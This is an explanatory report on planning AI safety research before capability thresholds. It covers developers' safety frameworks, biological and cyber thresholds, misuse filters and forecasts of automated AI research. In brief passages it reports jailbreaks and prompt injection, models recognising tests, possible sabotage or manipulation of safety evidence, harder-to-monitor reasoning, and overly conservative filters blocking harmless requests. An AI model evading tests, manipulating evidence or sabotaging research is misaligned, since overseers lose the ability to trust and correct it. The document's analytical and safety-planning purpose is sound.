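# Planning AI safety research before capability thresholds are reached

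## Capability thresholds and the research they call for

Companies that develop advanced AI expect their models to acquire dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing AI research with little human labour. Most leading developers have written down levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protections. Some of those protections already exist and need only money and effort to put in place, but others depend on unfinished research. Planning safety research ahead of the thresholds means deciding how much of it to do before the dangerous models exist and how much to leave until they do.

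The models discussed here are general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in two broad stages. In pre-training, they feed an enormous collection of text and other data through a large neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind those people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

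A model acquires its abilities through training rather than line-by-line programming, and researchers remain unsure which features of the data or the process produce them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. Developers therefore learn what a model can do through tests called evaluations. Testers will underestimate a model's abilities if they prompt it clumsily or give it too few tools. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

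### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which an AI model's developer says stronger safeguards are needed. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as protection against theft of the model's weights or a filter that blocks requests for weapons advice. A developer's safety framework is the published policy that links its thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

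These documents share a form that dates from 2023. Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk, developed the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, states the idea in general terms. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development when it needs more time to provide them.

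People who disagreed about the future could accept the same conditional commitment, which was part of its appeal. Someone who expected dangerous models soon would expect serious protections soon, while someone who thought them decades away would expect to fund little beyond testing. The commitment also appealed because it would create pressure inside the companies. In his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalled that the first goal had been to create "forcing functions" for work on reducing risk. A company that cannot release its next model without safeguard Y has a reason to fund the research behind Y now.

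### A worked example: the novice and the biological weapon

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make such a weapon, and few of those would want to. A model that could coach a beginner by looking at photographs and diagnosing mistakes would make the skill much less scarce. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

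Once a model passes the threshold, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, when there are signs that the threshold is near, the developer would probably have to pause, halt or deliberately slow development until its safeguards are adequate.

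Companies draw their own lines in roughly this region. Their wording, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) brings together, differs in whom the model helps and in what it helps them do:

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction, and deploy it |
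| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training, compared with the tools of 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent |
| Microsoft ("High") | Someone of medium skill | Develop and deliver a known weapon |

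A model could plausibly pass one capability threshold and fall short of another. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that companies also differ substantially in how they test whether a model has reached a threshold.

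The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Karnofsky suggested substitutes, ordered here from most to least expensive. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. A human expert could play a future model over a chat channel, which would reveal the steps where beginners most need help. The cheapest option is a set of questions easier than the real task, where a poor score suggests that the model is still far from the threshold.

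A high score on the quick tests is much less conclusive than a low one. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Applying the threshold therefore requires research on how to measure it, even before the question of safeguards arises.

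### Safeguards to install and safeguards to discover

Engineers already know how to implement some safeguards, such as restricting access to the weights, managing software updates centrally, logging internal use and vetting customers who want fewer restrictions. Managers can schedule this work, though it can be extensive. Anthropic had to expand several teams greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its biological threshold. Other safeguards depend on discoveries that no schedule can guarantee. Planning ahead matters most for these, since extra staff and money after the threshold may not produce the missing idea in time.

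Misuse filters are a fair success for early research that moved from the laboratory into use. In 2024 Karnofsky described getting models to reliably refuse harmful requests, without refusing nearly everything else, as an open problem with no guarantee of a solution by any given date. At the time, users could "jailbreak" models, or talk them out of their restrictions. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for models past its biological threshold, so the company developed more accurate classifiers, programs that screen both users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the new protections in May 2025 as a precaution, before it could say whether any model had definitely crossed the threshold.

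Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who had ten tries could still get past models' defences about half the time with prompt injection, which uses specially crafted inputs. Safeguards can also block too much. When Anthropic announced its new models in June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. A vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask similar questions, and vetting users partly solves this problem. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026),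 but Fable has the biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Filters do nothing once someone has stolen the weights, because a thief can remove the model's training to refuse. Ordinary precautions deter opportunists, but stopping the most capable states is much harder. The research organisation RAND, which grades security for model weights, describes its top level as "currently not possible". Anthropic has responded with what it calls moonshot projects, which explore unconventional forms of security.

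Developers who release their models' weights publicly have an even harder problem. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed the effect by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the knowledge from the pre-training data looks more robust, but it has to be done before the training run, and repeating a run is slow and very expensive. Developers who want to rely on this safeguard therefore need the method ready before the threshold is reached, whatever they think about sprints in general.

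The least settled area of research is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. It concerns the model's own conduct, unlike filters and locks, which guard against people. Alignment becomes pressing when a company relies on its models to write code, run experiments and help train their successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks developers at that stage for a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

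A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to one. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic supports these claims with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and direct tests of behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the behavioural evidence. A stronger case would need better ways to find out what a model tends to do when it does not expect anyone to check.

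### Before the threshold or after it

One strategy is to do the open research early. The basic reason, given by Karnofsky, is that dangerous capabilities might emerge rapidly, while important safeguards take a long time to develop. Lead time is the time from starting a piece of safety research to having its result in use, and warning time is the time from recognising that a threshold is near to crossing it. If lead time is longer than warning time, a developer that waits for the warning will be late. Some early work is also useful under many forecasts. Strong security for model weights, for example, helps against a wide range of threats, perhaps including some that nobody has yet described.

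Researchers who start early have to prepare for models that do not exist yet, so they may solve the wrong problem. Karnofsky conceded that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Anthropic had already allowed for this in 2023, when it deliberately left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood the models better. In July 2026 it still could not say in detail in advance which tests or safeguards those models would require.

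Because of that difficulty, the other strategy relies on a research sprint, a fast, concentrated safety effort that begins when a threshold is reached or about to be. Researchers could then study the dangerous system's actual failings. They would also have far more capable help, since AI systems able to cross the threshold could do much of the research themselves, working quickly and in large numbers. A few weeks of such research might seem more valuable than a year of human work on weaker models.

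The sprint may fail because competitors don't leave time for it, or because researchers can't trust the AI systems helping them. Anthropic warns that once models can automate AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind a safety case and may also be able to manipulate the evidence. Whether a problem can be left to the sprint therefore depends largely on whether today's models already show it in a form that researchers can study, and whether people can check a solution that an AI system produces.

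Most real plans mix the two strategies. Karnofsky wanted developers to forecast when a capability would arrive, staff the research accordingly, and leave a buffer by introducing safeguards when tests showed that the threshold was close. Google DeepMind's first framework provided for pausing development or release if a model reached its warning level too soon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define at least one level of risk that their models have not yet reached and to estimate when they will reach it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it does not treat the goals as binding.

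### Where things stand in late 2026

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published safety frameworks as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. It also records that six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework under commitments drawn up at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not yet published one.

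*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, and that its law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Five of the largest American developers have issued fuller versions, but assessors for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

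Leading models have begun to reach these thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels, High for capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers and Critical for those that create a new kind of threat. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. The model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI also reported that the model's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor, which weakened a safeguard as the capability grew. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement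 Tier* (2026), which draws on the company's system card.

Anthropic judges that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 has passed the novice threshold in biology. In the model's *System Card* (2026), it concludes with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic also assesses automated AI research, in which AI systems build and improve AI systems with little or no human labour, and places the model well below its human staff. This does not contradict OpenAI's rating, because Anthropic's threshold is demanding. It requires either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains.

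## Forecasting when a threshold will be reached

To prepare for a threshold, a developer has to turn the written definition into something it can measure, then estimate how far its next models are from reaching it. Both steps are especially hard for automated AI research because no single act would show that AI is speeding up its own development, whereas a tester can at least imagine the ideal experiment for measuring biological weapons capability.

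Under Anthropic's policy, this threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 described this as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. That wording was ambiguous, so in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Productivity can rise much faster than progress because researchers who write code in half the time may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for computing power to become free.

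Reported productivity gains are hard to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by the safety research group Redwood Research, explains what a reported fourfold gain would literally mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as highly as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

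### Extending the benchmark trend

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the trend in past scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't do this improved by only 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended the slower trend would have expected less than half the progress that followed.

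Whether a trend appears to have sped up depends on how the analyst draws it. More frequent model releases can make progress look faster on a chart of new records, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with scores interpolated between releases. It also fitted eight growth curves to each dataset.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Hours are easier to use in plans than index points, but the benchmark's longest task takes 30 hours, which limits the horizons it can measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd estimated from other scores that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of around 40 hours.

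A model that succeeds half the time is also far from being able to replace a member of staff. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Toby Ord (2026) discusses two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. At a 99 per cent success rate, one curve gives a time horizon one-twentieth as long as the other. Many kinds of useful work need that level of reliability, but there is not yet enough data to tell which curve is right.

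Benchmarks also favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection that Naam addresses. Even so, the gap is large enough to make the benchmark trend unsafe for predicting when research will be automated, though it is better evidence of changes in the speed of progress.

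### Tests that trip early

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was meant to guarantee a warning before a model reached a threshold, without predicting the date. It measured the distance to the threshold in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gives the same result with half the computing power, a model trained with it counts as having used twice as much as it actually did.

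The company designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without a new run.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning at 100 units. A developer who tests at 99 units gets no warning, then tests again at 396 and gets one. While staff complete the tests, effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer pauses.

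Anthropic tried to build a safety margin into its tests for autonomous abilities. It chose tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, since a developer could probably improve a 10 per cent success rate easily. Anthropic treated passing half the tasks as a warning.

How long a margin in computing power lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last about nine months, and the 1.5-fold margin left in the unlucky case would last about two. The same policy included a guess that security for models two levels up would take "multiple years of advance planning". The company could therefore use the buffer to decide when to stop, but the buffer was too short for all the research. To finish it, the company would have needed to start earlier or stay paused for longer. The company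 also promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next level, but these forecasts were not binding.

A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

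Some of Anthropic's tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step. A test with that flaw detects a capability late, so part of the safety buffer is gone before anyone notices. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. That should make each test more reliable, but it means models are tested less often.

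In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so that it would not depend on those assessments alone.

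The subjective evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

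The more concrete tests were also becoming less informative. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident in that judgement than before because its best task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

### Looking for precursors

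Another approach is to break the dangerous ability into parts and watch for each one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these parts as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the dangerous action. It arranges the skills in zones, from basic abilities to the red line. Apollo wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor skill as soon as they find it, before they release the model. The institutes could then alert one another.

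OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's scheme to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, mostly to write code. By August the agents were doing much more monitoring and technical support, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of their output. A marked rise in that share would be an early sign that people were also handing research decisions to the agents.

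The method works only if the list of precursors is right. A model with poor judgement about which experiment to run might compensate by running thousands, and an observer waiting for good judgement would then miss the acceleration. Precursors can also appear together, in which case tracking them gives little more warning than watching for the threshold itself. They are still useful when the final test is too hard to show progress, because a model can get much better at parts of the task before it completes the whole task once.

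### Measuring automated AI research in 2026

Companies can also look for acceleration in their own work. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few forecasts in this field have both included a date and come true by it, but OpenAI was forecasting its own project and judged the result itself.

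In the preceding six months, "under human direction" included people stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates that in October the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The weak areas matter most for a forecast because people will spend more of their time on them, and that work will determine how fast research progresses.

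Anthropic's figures are also high, but they mostly measure activity. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Neither figure shows how fast the models themselves are improving.

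For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

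The estimate also depends on other choices of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Most of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

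Whether a figure of 1.9 crosses the threshold depends on how much of the speedup is due to AI and which earlier period it is measured against. Taken literally, METR's numbers imply that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's definition had referred to 2018 to 2024. In Epoch's index, the faster trend begins in September 2024, about six months into METR's comparison period, so progress in that period may already have been faster on average than in the older one. If so, the same measurements could show more than a doubling against the older baseline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed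 the threshold.

The recognition may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that opinion on 5 November, nearly four months later. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

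Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, could offer a separate check. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested using it to track effective compute. Loss cannot show which abilities come with an improvement or how much of the improvement AI researchers caused, but it does not depend on a staff survey or on tasks that can become too easy to measure further progress.

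Records of real work suggest a slower advance. Naam finds that the length of research task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted. Extending the benchmark trend would give the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. By his calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which puts the estimate at about 12 minutes. Anthropic has not released data detailed enough for the same comparison.

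Naam considers the possibility that Anthropic is simply further ahead than the others. Planners can reasonably conclude that automated research has clearly begun and has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, but that nobody can yet say how large the effect is across the industry. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

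### How short the warning can be

Anthropic's coding results show how quickly a model can go from usually failing at a kind of work to usually succeeding. The success rate on the company's hardest tasks was 76 per cent in May 2026 and, by implication, about 26 per cent six months earlier. A developer that began a one-year research project in response to the earlier score would have been halfway through it when the later score arrived.

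In another of the company's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported, and by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed.

Neither test is a capability threshold, and both measure coding, which attracts effort that broader abilities may not. Replacing a research staff takes many skills at once, so the final progress toward that threshold could be slower. But when every model scores close to zero, a test cannot distinguish a model that can almost do the task from one that is far from able to. A very low score therefore doesn't guarantee that planners have several years, which matters particularly for research that needs a laboratory trial or a new training run.

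### Planning over a spread of dates

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues against choosing the most convincing forecast and working to its date. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In an August interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he kept the same median and said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

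Ord gives two reasons for such a wide spread. Informed people disagree, and nobody has good reason to be sure that their own side's judgment is better. Many of these people are also very uncertain. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting powerful AI soon, but he gives it only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, the most likely single year in his forecast. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than 25 years.

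Officials who hear this may pick whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Others may wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, but Ord expects it to last until the events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

A useful figure for planning is the chance that a piece of work will be finished in time. Ord puts the probability of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. Kokotajlo's forecast is worse for slow projects. Ord reads it as giving work that takes effect by January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends, a 72 per cent chance of being in time. The chance falls to 37 per cent for work that takes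 effect by January 2033 and 24 per cent by January 2037. Some slow projects are worth doing even at these odds, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

Ord argues that planners should also give near dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if the threshold were reached early. But planning only for the next two years would also be a mistake, because training researchers or founding a new field produces results slowly and could matter enormously if there is time. Governments, leading companies and technical methods may all have changed if the wait is long, so Ord would put less into plans that depend on the details of today's situation.

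His dates for transformative AI can't be used as dates for a safety framework's thresholds, because transformative AI is vaguer and generally more distant than the thresholds companies have written down, some of which their models have already reached. For automated research, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that AI will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for March 2028, and on Cotra's reading the doubling of progress has already happened. Each threshold needs its own range of dates, and the range for automated research should include the possibility that no warning time is left.

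A developer can compare each project's lead time with the early end of that spread. If a project would finish too late, the developer has to start it now, shorten it, or plan to pause development until it is done. The developer can also cut some lead time without knowing the date. For example, it can recruit participants and secure approval for a laboratory trial in advance, so that the experiment can start as soon as there is a warning. It can also tie spending to measurements, such as a set rise in the share of research tasks that agents finish unaided, and revise the forecast with each new model.

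## Why some research has to start early

To decide what to start now, a developer needs to know when the threshold is likely to be reached and which kinds of work benefit from an early start. About a decade before AI models began to cross capability thresholds, philosophers and cryptographers had worked out much of the answer to the second question.

### How timing changes the value of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described five ways the value of work depends on when people do it. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and AI was one of his main examples.

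Only one of the five effects, nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that a different risk mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She could not have known this at the start, but she would have achieved more by waiting. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, when people would also have better tools.

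Course setting, which means correcting a field's direction, is more valuable the earlier it happens, because more of the later work benefits. For example, showing that a popular safety test measures the wrong thing helps everyone who would otherwise have relied on it.

Self-improvement is also best done early. A student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50, and an organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, benefits for as long as it lasts. Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can bring far higher returns for a while, and Ord thought an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

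The last effect is serial depth, which means that some stages of work cannot start until earlier ones are finished. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a line of research has many such stages, adding a lot of researchers late will not finish it quickly. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, and he could not say how far ahead such research should begin.

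He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give recruits something concrete to work on.

That advice assumed a long wait. In a survey Ord cited, the median expert gave AI a 50 per cent chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. The decade he wrote about ended in 2024, and models have since crossed several thresholds, so his reasoning now supports doing much more direct work. Recruitment that takes 20 years to produce results has lost most of its advantage for these thresholds. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem, since researchers can now study systems similar to the ones they are worried about.

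### When nobody knows the date

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is another reason to start early. If it arrives late, many more people will have worked on its safety than if it arrives soon, probably with more money and attention. An extra year of work usually adds less when much has already been done, so it counts for more if AI arrives soon. Only people working now can help prepare for an early arrival, since those who join the field in ten years can help only if AI arrives late.

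Cotton-Barratt models a problem of unknown difficulty, which might take ten researcher-years to solve or ten thousand. He argues that the chance of success then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 researcher-years to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total that the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. Suppose that total is 100 researcher-years if AI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes late. An extra researcher-year has ten times the effect in the early case. Even if the early case is only a fifth as likely, preparing for it is worth twice as much as preparing for the late one.

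The full comparison also allows for nearsightedness:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The value of extra work on an AI safety problem depends on how likely the problem is to arise, how relevant today's work is to it, and how many resources it will receive in total. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare an early case, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a later case, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates were that the early case is 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later case will receive 10 times the total resources. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

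A second model assumes that work attracts more work, as in Ord's growth effect. If researchers raise the total done so far by 1 per cent, it stays 1 per cent higher permanently. The value of new work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate was three times as much for the late case. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so this model makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

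The estimates varied too much to settle the question. The product of the three ratios in the first model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answers, to 153, using the highest. Still, the calculation shows that a low probability is a poor reason to ignore an early date. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would ignore such dates anyway, because someone who spends 20 years preparing for a 1 per cent chance will probably look foolish afterwards.

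The same model also supports leaving work to a research sprint. If AI systems do an enormous amount of safety research after the threshold, x becomes so large that a human researcher-year today adds almost nothing to it. But this depends on the sprint happening and lasting long enough. It also assumes that the research is limited by labour, whereas some projects take years however many people work on them.

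### Mosca's inequality

Replacing the world's ciphers is a project that has to start early. Online banking and private messages depend on public-key cryptography, whose security rests on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them efficiently. Nobody has built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when the machine exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting such traffic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

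The cryptographer Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that replacing ciphers must begin well before a quantum computer can break them, and even earlier for data that must stay secret for a long time. Cryptographers write his rule as X + Y > Z, where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to replace the ciphers, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break them. If the inequality holds, it is already too late to protect everything.

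Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 15 years, needs 10 years to replace its ciphers, and expects a quantum computer to break the old ones 20 years from now. The last records it sends under the old ciphers, in year 10, must stay secret until year 25, five years after those ciphers are broken. To protect every record, the hospital would have to finish the replacement by year 5, so it should have started five years ago.

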